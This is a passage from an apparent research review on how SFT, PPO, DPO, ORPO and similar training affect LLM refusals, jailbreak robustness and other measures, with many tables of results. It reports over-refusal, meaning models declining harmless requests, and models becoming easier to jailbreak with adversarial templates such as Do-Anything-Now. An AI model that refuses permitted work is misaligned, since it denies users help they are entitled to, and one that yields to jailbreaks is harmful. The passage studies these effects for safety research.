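PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points depends on the arena votes. Without them, PPO scores 0.2 points lower than DPO on average. The results therefore support the claim that PPO did less damage on the one dataset in the comparison that damaged safety, but not that PPO is safer in general. In coding, by contrast, PPO scored higher than DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points.

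In the arena result, PPO lost 12.4 points in safety and gained 5.5 in instruction following, while DPO lost 24.5 and gained 6.6. PPO therefore achieved most of DPO's gain in instruction following with about half the loss in safety.

Theory doesn't predict this difference, because with the same reward and the same $\beta$, both methods have the same optimum, the exponential tilt of the reference model. The difference must come from something the theory leaves out or from the settings. PPO may have stopped further from its optimum, its separate reward model may have learned the voters' dislike of refusals less well, or training on fresh answers may have helped. Comparing PPO and DPO models at the same KL divergence from the SFT model would help separate these explanations. Little more can be concluded from one run of each method on one dataset.

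### Effects of SFT and preference training on five measures

The Tülu experiments start after SFT, so they don't measure the effects of SFT itself. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) tested models before SFT, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO. They started with plain pretrained models, namely Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B and the original Llama 7B. They fine-tuned each one on the preferred answers in about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, then applied PPO and DPO separately to the resulting model, using the same comparisons.

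The table gives results across the four models. The changes in truthfulness and privacy are relative to the pretrained models' scores and are averaged over PPO and DPO.

| Measure | Test | Change from pretrained model | Stage with the most effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence | No clear change | Neither |
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 stereotyped statements the model agrees with | From below 0.4 to above 0.8 | SFT |
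| Ethics | Share of 983 wrong actions the model fails to call wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, with further gains from PPO and DPO |
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% lower | SFT |
| Privacy | Share of private details the model reveals when asked | 12% higher | PPO and DPO |

The middle checkpoint shows that SFT caused most of the rise in stereotypes and most of the loss of truthfulness. Someone who compared only the first and last models would attribute both changes to RLHF. Li and colleagues count SFT as a step of RLHF, as is common, but their headline figures therefore combine the effect of imitating answers with the effect of training on comparisons between them.

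The toxicity results show that SFT and preference training can have opposite effects. A toxicity detector rated 5.7% of the preferred answers in the training data as highly toxic, and 8.6% of the rejected ones. SFT teaches the model to imitate the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. Preference training then teaches it to favour the preferred answers over the rejected ones, which are more often toxic. In these models, SFT raised toxicity slightly and preference training lowered it by about the same amount.

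This also means that the verdict on SFT applies to a particular kind of SFT, in which models imitate whichever of two answers a crowdworker preferred. Many developers instead use demonstrations that they have written or selected for quality. Some of the preferred answers are bad. In one pair, a user asks how to steal an identity, and the preferred answer recommends malware while the rejected one asks how the user plans to do it. Li and colleagues picked out this pair as likely to do harm, then checked such guesses against estimates of each example's influence on the model, which mostly agreed.

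Privacy is the measure closest to refusal. In each prompt, the user lists several people's phone numbers or other details, says they are private, and then asks for one, which the model should decline to give. Most of the increase in disclosure came after SFT, during PPO and DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that comparisons rewarding helpfulness made the models more inclined to do what the user had just asked. Their explanation is consistent with the arena results, but the test is artificial because the user who asks for the detail also supplied it.

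### Whether a pretrained model is a fair baseline

The stereotype and ethics results both depend on yes-or-no questions, and a pretrained model's answers to such questions may not be meaningful. Each prompt ends with "Between Yes and No, I choose" for the model to complete. Li and colleagues checked that all four pretrained models always replied with "Yes" or "No", but a model can follow this format even if its answer doesn't depend on the content of the question.

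The first version of the paper (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports results by size for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, based on the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word. The pretrained 70-million-parameter model agreed with none of the stereotypes and failed to condemn only 0.1% of the wrong actions, while the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to condemn 96.9%. The 70-million-parameter model is far too small to hold a sensible conversation, so its scores are not evidence of better morals.

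The answers also changed with the instructions. The largest pretrained model agreed with 37.5% of the stereotypes when prompted to align with human morals, and with 99.5% when the prompt invited biased language. This sensitivity to wording makes the pretrained model's answers a poor baseline for measuring the effects of training.

The scoring of the two tests is also a problem. "Yes" is always the wrong answer to the stereotype questions and always the right answer to the ethics questions, because all 983 actions are wrong. A model that became more likely to say "Yes" would therefore look both more prejudiced and more ethical, which is roughly what the paper reports. The table shows how often "Yes" was the more likely answer, based on figures from the first version.

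| Model | Training | "Yes" to stereotypes | "Yes" to "Is this action morally wrong?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | None | 25% | 3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | SFT | 91% | 52% |
| Pythia 2.8B | PPO | 100% | 79% |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 75% | 2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | None | 38% | 62% |
| Pythia 6.9B | SFT | 86% | 79% |
| Pythia 6.9B | PPO | 100% | 80% |
| Pythia 6.9B | DPO | 80% | 46% |

For SFT and PPO, "Yes" became more common on both tests in both models, so a general shift towards "Yes" could explain much of the change. It can't explain the DPO results, where the models agreed with more stereotypes but condemned as many wrong actions as before, or fewer. Li and colleagues suggest that sycophancy caused the rise in agreement. But the prompts don't present the stereotypes as the user's opinion, so this is at most a loose kind of sycophancy. Adding inoffensive false statements and harmless actions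 to the tests would have shown whether the models were judging the content or just saying "Yes".

The truthfulness results have a similar weakness. The questions offer four or five options, so guessing should give 20–25%, but in the first version the 2.8-billion-parameter model fell from 36.8% to 13.8% after SFT. Either it had learned to prefer common misconceptions, or it had stopped answering in the required form, which was to repeat one of the options. Li and colleagues report how often the pretrained models kept to that form (92–100% in the later version), but not how often the tuned models did. One printed answer mixes two options, giving the number of the first with the text of the second.

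The two versions of the paper report different effects of DPO. In the first, DPO reduced toxicity and usually reduced privacy leaks, but worsened the ethics score in the larger models. In the second, it had no clear effect on toxicity, increased leaks and improved the ethics score. One likely reason is that DPO started from different models. In the second version, it started from the SFT model. The first version doesn't specify, but its DPO models' accuracy on the truthfulness questions (34.1% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model) is much closer to the pretrained model's than to the SFT model's, which suggests that DPO started from the pretrained model. If so, this is further evidence that SFT caused the loss of truthfulness.

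### Newer models and the limits of category tests

All these models are old. Later experiments support the findings that changing the preference data affects some categories far more than others and that average scores can hide this. They provide less evidence about the specific finding on arena votes, because none of the experiments below repeats the arena-vote training on a newer model.

The study closest in design is *When Data is the Algorithm*, by Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025). They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the same SFT, then trained them with DPO on five open datasets, keeping the training settings fixed. One dataset contained only pairs of code samples, and the table shows how training on it changed each model.

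| Benchmark | Llama, SFT → DPO | Qwen, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing code) | 57.9 → 70.7 | 72.7 → 84.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 → 56.2 | 51.6 → 52.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 55.0 → 45.1 | 59.2 → 59.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 60.4 → 53.4 | 60.9 → 61.2 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 76.4 → 69.9 | 73.2 → 70.5 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 50.1 → 50.2 | 56.6 → 58.1 |

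Llama's average score barely moved, although it gained nearly 13 points in coding and lost nearly 10 on science questions. With the same preference pairs and SFT data, Qwen improved about as much in coding and lost little elsewhere. A side effect measured on one model may therefore not appear in another. Llama's truthfulness score also rose nine points, which is hard to attribute to the data because it is all code. The rise may mean that such scores depend on how a model answers as well as on what it knows.

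Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, its ranking matched the recorded preference for only 70–80% of pairs. The mismatches could be errors in either the reward model or the recorded preferences, but there are enough of them that the datasets could contain many unintended preferences.

Their 14 benchmarks don't test for refusals or toxic text. The dataset with the highest average score could therefore be the worst for safety, and these results wouldn't show whether any of the datasets made Llama less safe, as the arena votes did with Tülu 2.

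### Who wrote the answers

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured safety while varying the source of the answers in the preference data. They first used SFT to train six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on a mix of general and safety data. They then built several sets of preference pairs from the same 10,000 prompts. In one set, the model in training wrote all the answers and a reward model picked the best and worst. In others, the preferred answer came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or human-approved data, and the rejected answer came from the model in training. Two more sets drew answers from a pool of models.

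The source of the answers seemed to make little difference on general benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, average scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.58. It made a large difference on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set of adversarial tests. Models trained on their own answers had the lowest attack success rates in every family. Those trained on pairs from a pool had higher rates, and those trained to prefer a stronger model's answers over their own had the highest.

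Wang and colleagues argue that the preferred and rejected answers were too easy to tell apart in the pairs with GPT-4o answers. The DPO loss on these pairs dropped almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the two kinds of answer. A model can fit such data by learning to write like GPT-4o, without learning which requests to decline. This resembles the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues traced to differences between the models that wrote the winning and losing answers.

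The choice of pairs may explain why the result from Wang and colleagues also differs from the SORRY-Bench experiment, in which DPO on a model's own answers made the model refuse less. Most of the pairs in that experiment contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues drew several answers to each prompt and kept the two extremes, which makes a real difference in safety more likely. Both results fit the idea that the answers in a safety pair should differ in how they treat the request and in as little else as possible.

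The general scores and the attack success rates come from separate training runs, one on general prompts and the other on safety prompts, so the comparison doesn't show that any single model kept its abilities while losing its safety. Attack success rate also doesn't measure over-refusal.

The general averages also combine differences in opposite directions. With GPT-4o's answers as the preferred ones, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 0.37 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 0.47 after training on the original dataset. It scored 0.50 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.39. The two differences nearly cancel, leaving averages of 0.50 and 0.51.

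Other work gives some support for careful pairing. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B did better after DPO on 5,406 filtered pairs with clearly contrasting answers than after DPO on the larger dataset they came from. Training on the filtered pairs lowered the share of harmless test requests it declined from 10.8% to 8.8%. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B declined 69% of them after DPO, so good pairs don't guarantee that a model will accept harmless requests. Developers have reached similar conclusions about who should write the answers. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes trying human-written refusals as the preferred answers and choosing refusals written by the model itself instead.

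### Later comparisons of algorithms

Newer evidence on PPO and DPO also fits the idea that the choice of algorithm matters less when the data clearly favour safe answers. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained one SFT model with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. The data combined about 10,000 general comparisons with 11,000 safety comparisons, each pairing a safe answer with an unsafe one. The paper is recent, but the model is again the original Llama 7B.

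PPO and DPO scored highest on safety. ORPO was the weakest of the four algorithms, and its safety score fell sharply on requests from datasets it hadn't been trained on. The safety measure is better than most because it counts harmful requests answered and harmless requests declined as separate errors before combining them with a general harmlessness rating. A language model judged the responses. Its judgements matched those of human annotators 98.4% of the time on safety but only 63.2% of the time on conciseness, so the paper's conclusions about style are less secure.

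Janiak and colleagues tested an intended effect, because their preference pairs were meant to teach safety, among other things. The 12-point gap between PPO and DPO appeared when the data worked against safety, which was not the case in their experiment. It was also not the case in the DPO tests in *Is DPO Superior to PPO For LLM Alignment?*, which used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. That paper proposes extra SFT on the training dataset before DPO, so that the model's outputs start closer to the answers in the preference pairs. The same step may not protect refusals during training on arena votes, since SFT on the winning answers would train the model to imitate many that complied.

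## Controlled experiments on the training objective and the amount of training

Many developers fine-tune a finished assistant on a narrow task, such as maths, without meaning to change how it handles harmful requests. Researchers can study the effects by keeping the task the same and varying either the objective (the loss that training minimises) or the amount of training.

### Six objectives on the same tasks

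Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six training objectives. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and repeated some runs on four Gemma and Qwen models. Each run used one of four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school maths), engineering questions, legal reasoning or cybersecurity. They trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and stopped each run after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000.

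Three of the objectives were SFT, DPO and ORPO. The others were variants of SFT:

- KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
- Conditional fine-tuning puts a marker for safe or unsafe content before each prompt, and the model also receives a marker when in use.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for some bad behaviour to half of the training prompts. The hope is that the model will associate the behaviour with the request and avoid it otherwise.

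Vennemeyer and colleagues measured task accuracy and attack success rate under five kinds of adversarial wording. At 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, attack success rates were similar across objectives. With more tokens, the paper reports, vulnerability grew fastest in SFT and DPO models, while ORPO and KL-regularised models lost much less robustness.

They also tested how often the models gave answers typical of a Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic personality. At 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, such answers became more common after SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not significantly after ORPO or KL-regularised training. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable, so the models' behaviour did not decline across the board.

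### Average attack success rates

The paper's averages support the robustness claim much more weakly. The table shows the average attack success rate (%) for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across attacks and token budgets, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Objective | GSM8K | Engineering | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
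| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |

Outside GSM8K, all the intervals within each column overlap. On GSM8K, ORPO has the lowest rate, followed by SFT and DPO, and KL-regularised training has the highest.

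Averaged over budgets, KL-regularised models are 3 points more vulnerable than SFT models, and the two intervals don't overlap. Although an average can hide differences in growth, this result is still evidence against the claim about KL regularisation. If both groups started out equally vulnerable and the KL-regularised models then became less vulnerable than the SFT models, their average should be lower. The main plot of growth covers only one of the five kinds of attack, so the pattern may differ for the others.

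ORPO's rate on GSM8K at 800,000 tokens was 8.7%, higher than its average of 6.8%. If both figures cover the same attacks, ORPO's vulnerability changed as training continued. Inoculation prompting had a rate of 9.3% at the same token budget, slightly below its average.

### Differences besides the objective

The training data also wasn't exactly the same for each objective. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected ones for DPO and ORPO, so these two methods had safety examples that plain SFT lacked. ORPO's low rate on GSM8K may partly reflect this extra safety data. Matching the data is a general problem in such comparisons. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trained SFT models on 20,000 prompts but ORPO models on 11,179, because ORPO needed preference pairs.

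The DPO loss printed in the paper is also not the standard one, because it has no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)]\big)$$

In standard DPO, every pair starts with the same weight, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The printed loss gives much less initial weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. For example, if the log-probability is −20 for a safe answer and −60 for an unsafe one, and $\beta = 0.1$, the pair's initial weight is $\sigma(-4)$, or about 0.018. A model that already assigns unsafe answers a low probability would learn almost nothing from the safety pairs. This problem disappears if the equation is only shorthand and the code used standard DPO.

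The printed KL term has a minus sign, which would reward the model for moving away from its starting point. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes a penalty. More importantly, the coefficient was only 0.001, so a divergence of 10 would change the loss by 0.01. With such a weak penalty, KL-regularised training should be very close to SFT, which makes the 3-point difference in their attack success rates on GSM8K hard to explain. The paper mentions no repeated training runs, so some of the difference may be chance.

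All six objectives used the same learning rate, which keeps the comparison simple but may make it unfair, because a rate that suits SFT can be too high for a preference loss. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps often cause the safety losses that people attribute to fine-tuning itself. A fairer comparison would tune these settings separately for each objective.

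### Starting models that look alike

Even with the objective, data and settings fixed, the loss of refusals can depend on much earlier training. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took six copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as web pages, maths or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. They then gave all six copies the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

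After SFT, the copies scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then reduced refusal by different amounts. The table shows the reductions in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Harmful requests from | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
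| Overall | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The overall difference of 8 points is larger than any gap between objectives that Vennemeyer and colleagues found, although the tests were different. A comparison of objectives on one starting model may therefore not hold for another, even one with the same scores. Training on UltraFeedback had barely changed the safety score of Tülu 2 13B, so the same preference pairs can damage one model without harming another.

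Models can also lose refusals without training on preference data. Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety copies with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Both learned the task equally well and refused fewer harmful requests afterwards, though the safety copy's refusal rate again fell far less. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" near the start of each answer, and a separate classifier agreed with this method on 97–99% of answers.

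### How long to train

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared models after the same number of training tokens, but a developer usually trains until the model is good enough at its task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that safety comparisons should also use models trained to that point. Otherwise, the researcher's arbitrary choice of learning rate or training length can determine the result.

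The two approaches can rank methods differently. In the GSM8K runs at 800,000 tokens, the ORPO model had 60.0% accuracy and an attack success rate of 8.7%, while the inoculation-prompting model had 73.5% accuracy and an attack success rate of 9.3%. A developer who needs 70% accuracy could not use that ORPO model. More training might raise its accuracy enough, but might also make it more vulnerable.

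Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets. For each combination, they used four LoRA settings and made five passes through the data, saving the model after each pass, which gave them 400 versions to test. For the four datasets with checkable answers, they could pick the most accurate version, as a developer would. They then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions from four sources and used Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe content, to judge the answers.

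On average, harmful answers became more common during the first two passes through the training data and then less common. For the Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters, the final rate was close to the rate before tuning. Accuracy was usually highest at the end, so the version a developer would choose was often safer than an earlier one.

This is another reason to be cautious about the claim that vulnerability keeps rising with training. By the token counts in Vishnubhotla and colleagues' paper, an average GSM8K problem and its solution take about 525 tokens. The budgets in *Objective Matters* therefore range from roughly 50 problems to 1,500, which is a fifth of the training set. The reported rise could reverse with further training. However, the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained only with SFT, at a learning rate ten times higher,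 and used no adversarial wording.

### How an incoherent model can look safe

Training on a narrow task can also damage a model's ability to answer open questions, which can distort its safety score. In an invented example, three models each receive 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals | Harmful answers | Incoherent answers | Harmful share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 75 | 20 | 5 | 21% |
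| Version A | 90 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| Version B | 3 | 2 | 95 | 40% |

Version B has the lowest attack success rate, at 2%, because it hardly ever produces a usable answer. If incoherent answers are never harmful, the rate is a product of two quantities:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = P(\text{coherent}) \times P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{coherent})$$

For version B this is 0.05 × 0.40. Its rate is low only because it rarely answers coherently. When it does, it is more likely to do harm than the model before tuning, although five coherent answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

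The scoring method can also reverse the conclusion about version B. Its refusal rate would be 98% under a judge that counts everything except compliance as a refusal, but 3% under a search for refusal phrases. A judge that misclassifies nonsense as unsafe content would label 97% of version B's answers unsafe.

The last of these errors occurred in experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, where training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, made some models answer harmful questions with a single letter. Training on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions, had a similar effect. The table shows results for the most accurate LoRA version in each case.

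| Model | Training task | Task accuracy, before → after | Answers judged harmful, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | ARC | 78.2% → 86.9% | 27.0% → 48.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | BoolQ | 87.2% → 90.1% | 27.0% → 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | ARC | 86.4% → 91.0% | 6.8% → 35.8% |

The two ARC results for Qwen are less alarming than they look because Llama Guard labelled many one-letter answers unsafe. In one printed example, it also labelled a bare "FALSE" unsafe when a user asked for help destroying evidence of a murder. Such an answer gives the user no help, so the score reflects a loss of ability rather than a willingness to assist. The low BoolQ score for Qwen3 4B may be equally uninformative, because a model that answers only "True" or "False" can't give harmful instructions.

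Accuracy on the training task rose in every row, so it would not have revealed the problem. Evaluations have to measure competence on the safety questions themselves. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model (here GPT-2). High perplexity coincided with suspicious safety scores. But fluent text can have low perplexity even if it is irrelevant, so it would help to have people or a judge model check whether the answers address the question.

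The results also depended on which requests were used to test the model. After tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was less harmful than before on requests from SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a set of unambiguously malicious requests from BeaverTails. The way safety was measured mattered too. Judging compliance usually yielded more failures than using Llama Guard, because a model can comply with a request without giving dangerous information. For the smallest Llama model, one measure sometimes improved while the other worsened.

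*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* describes an incoherent model that did look safe. Before any tuning, Qwen 2.5 7B refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa by the judge's count, but 96.2% of those refusals were of low quality. Often the model had not engaged with the prompt at all. The table compares it with models tuned on the 3,000 human-corrected examples. All three refused every harmful prompt.

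| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness (0–1) | Language quality of refusals (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT, then DPO | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |

The DPO model's scores are nearly identical to those of the untuned model, so DPO may have reduced over-refusal by undoing the SFT. This makes the experiment much weaker evidence that DPO taught the model when to refuse.

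### Generalisation and diversity

A method can also do well on prompts like those in its training data and fail on others. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested this for SFT, PPO and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. They used the original Llama 7B and had GPT-4 compare its answers with reference answers.

PPO beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Its advantage in generalisation was clearest on the hardest test, where each prompt contained several instructions that built on one another. When models trained to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, summary quality fell by about the same amount for all three methods.

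The main drawback of PPO was a loss of diversity. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning. PPO summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT summaries. PPO also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike, but best-of-16 sampling, which also used a reward model, did not. The reward model alone therefore doesn't explain the loss.

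Strengthening the KL penalty reduced diversity further. The exponential tilt predicts the opposite, because at the optimum a stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the more varied SFT model. The trained models evidently did not match the theoretical optimum.

The loss of diversity may not extend to ordinary chat. In early tests on instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity, though they suspected their measures worked poorly on long answers. Janiak and colleagues, who also tested DPO, KTO and ORPO, found similar overall diversity across methods. Diversity declined from SFT only on a measure based on meaning, and not with ORPO.

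### Why ORPO ranks differently

Unlike Kirk and colleagues, Janiak and colleagues measured how models handled harmful requests. ORPO's weak safety results in their experiments appear to contradict the claim that it protects robustness. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that models answered. The models trained on safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the other two tests were new to them.

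| Starting model | Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Llama 7B | Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| Llama 7B | ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Llama 7B | KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| Llama 7B | PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama 7B | DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2 | ORPO | 10.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2 | DPO | 7.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
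| Qwen2 | KTO | 1.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |

ORPO was again the weakest preference method on Qwen2. DPO did better than KTO on Llama but much worse than KTO on Qwen2. The comparison with SFT is not fair, because its training data contained only general instructions, while the other methods also had safety pairs.

ORPO may have done well in one study and badly in the other because it changes models little and the two studies started from different models. Small changes would preserve the refusals of the assistant used by Vennemeyer and colleagues, which already refused harmful requests, but would leave the models used by Janiak and colleagues unsafe, since those had few refusals to begin with. Consistent with this, ORPO models learned GSM8K more slowly than the others at small budgets, and in the Llama experiments their answers stayed closest to the SFT model's in conciseness. Neither study compared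 the methods at equal distance from the starting model, which would test this explanation directly.

More training can also increase refusals. When Janiak and colleagues trained with PPO on data that rewarded safety, false refusals rose steeply once the KL divergence exceeded about 6, so they set the penalty to keep the divergence below that level. Their final models rarely refused harmless prompts, but those prompts were ordinary instructions, not requests that resemble harmful ones. The number of false refusals counted also depended on which model judged the responses. Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o agreed on false refusals about 99% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini agreed with either of them only about half the time.

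## What developers' records show about checkpoints and released updates

Controlled experiments mostly use small models and simplified training recipes, so the same side effects may not appear when a developer builds a full assistant. Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage, so anyone can check for them by running the same tests at several points in a realistic recipe. *Represented but misread* (2026) used three recent models with such checkpoints: OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5.

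An earlier checkpoint can prevent a false conclusion about why one model refuses more than another. Lu and colleagues gave the same SFT and DPO to differently pretrained copies of one model, and also tested checkpoints from partway through DPO. The copy that had seen safety text last started DPO with the lower refusal rate but ended with the higher one, because it lost fewer refusals during DPO.

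The weakness of these records is that data and method change together. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the loss, prompts, source of answers and learning rate typically all change. The order of stages also varies, with DPO coming before reinforcement learning in OLMo 3 and after it in Apertus 1.5. The stages do not always form a single sequence either. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that OLMo 3's Instruct branch starts from the SFT checkpoint of its Think branch, which writes out its reasoning before answering.

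Developers try many data mixes and settings and publish the checkpoints that do best on their own tests, so an ordinary run of the same recipe could have larger side effects than a published checkpoint.

### Tülu 3 at three sizes

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and reports their scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Each cell in the table gives the three scores in that order. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language model acting as judge prefers the tested model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length. MATH consists of competition problems.

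| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (six tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| Average of all tests | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |

DPO raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by 19 to 23 points at every model size, but it lowered safety scores. The overall average rose each time, so the drop in safety can't be seen from the average alone. The 405B model's safety score fell the least, but it was the lowest of any size both after SFT and after DPO.

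Preference-based fine-tuning raised the MATH score by 10.5 points for the 8B model and 8.6 for the 70B model, but lowered it by 3.5 for the 405B model. RLVR more than made up that loss.

RLVR also changed safety scores, although its prompts covered only maths and precise instructions. The 8B model lost another 1.7 points, while the 405B model regained 1.2. Anyone comparing only the SFT checkpoint with the finished 8B model would therefore attribute too much of the loss to preference training.

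Lambert and colleagues also kept a second set of tests that they didn't look at during development. These tests sometimes gave a different picture of the same skill:

| Skill, model | Change after DPO, development test | Change after DPO, unseen test |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, 8B | +10.5 (MATH) | +0.7 (DeepMind Mathematics) |
| Maths, 70B | +8.6 (MATH) | −0.3 (DeepMind Mathematics) |
| Reasoning, 8B | −2.1 (BigBench-Hard) | +5.6 (AGIEval) |
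| Coding, 70B | −0.5 (HumanEval) | +10.8 (BigCodeBench) |

A capability profile that uses one test per category could show a gain or a loss depending on which test is chosen. Safety had no unseen test, so the safety results come entirely from tests that the developers used to make decisions.

### The safety tests that moved

Lambert and colleagues also give the 8B and 70B models' scores on each safety test. A classifier called WildGuard judged whether each answer was a refusal.

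| Test | Requests | 8B: SFT → DPO → RLVR | 70B: SFT → DPO → RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful requests inside jailbreak templates | 88.3 → 69.7 → 62.0 | 93.7 → 69.0 → 67.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 400 requests using 13 kinds of attack | 95.8 → 87.0 → 85.5 | 95.3 → 87.0 → 86.7 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless, all with adversarial wording | 86.7 → 81.1 → 78.8 | 88.6 → 86.3 → 86.2 |
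| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests | 98.4 → 94.4 → 94.7 | 98.8 → 97.8 → 97.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 items, just under half adversarial | 99.2 → 98.9 → 98.5 | 99.1 → 99.2 → 98.9 |
| XSTest | 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless lookalikes | 90.4 → 92.4 → 93.3 | 91.1 → 94.9 → 92.4 |

Scores on the Do-Anything-Now test fell most during DPO, accounting for 3.1 of the 5.9 points lost from the 8B model's safety average and 4.1 of the 5.4 points lost from the 70B model's. The test puts harmful requests from HarmBench into adversarial templates. Refusals of HarmBench requests without the templates fell by only 4.0 points for the 8B model and 1.0 point for the 70B model. DPO therefore mainly made the models easier to trick with adversarial wording, and only slightly more willing to answer plain harmful requests.

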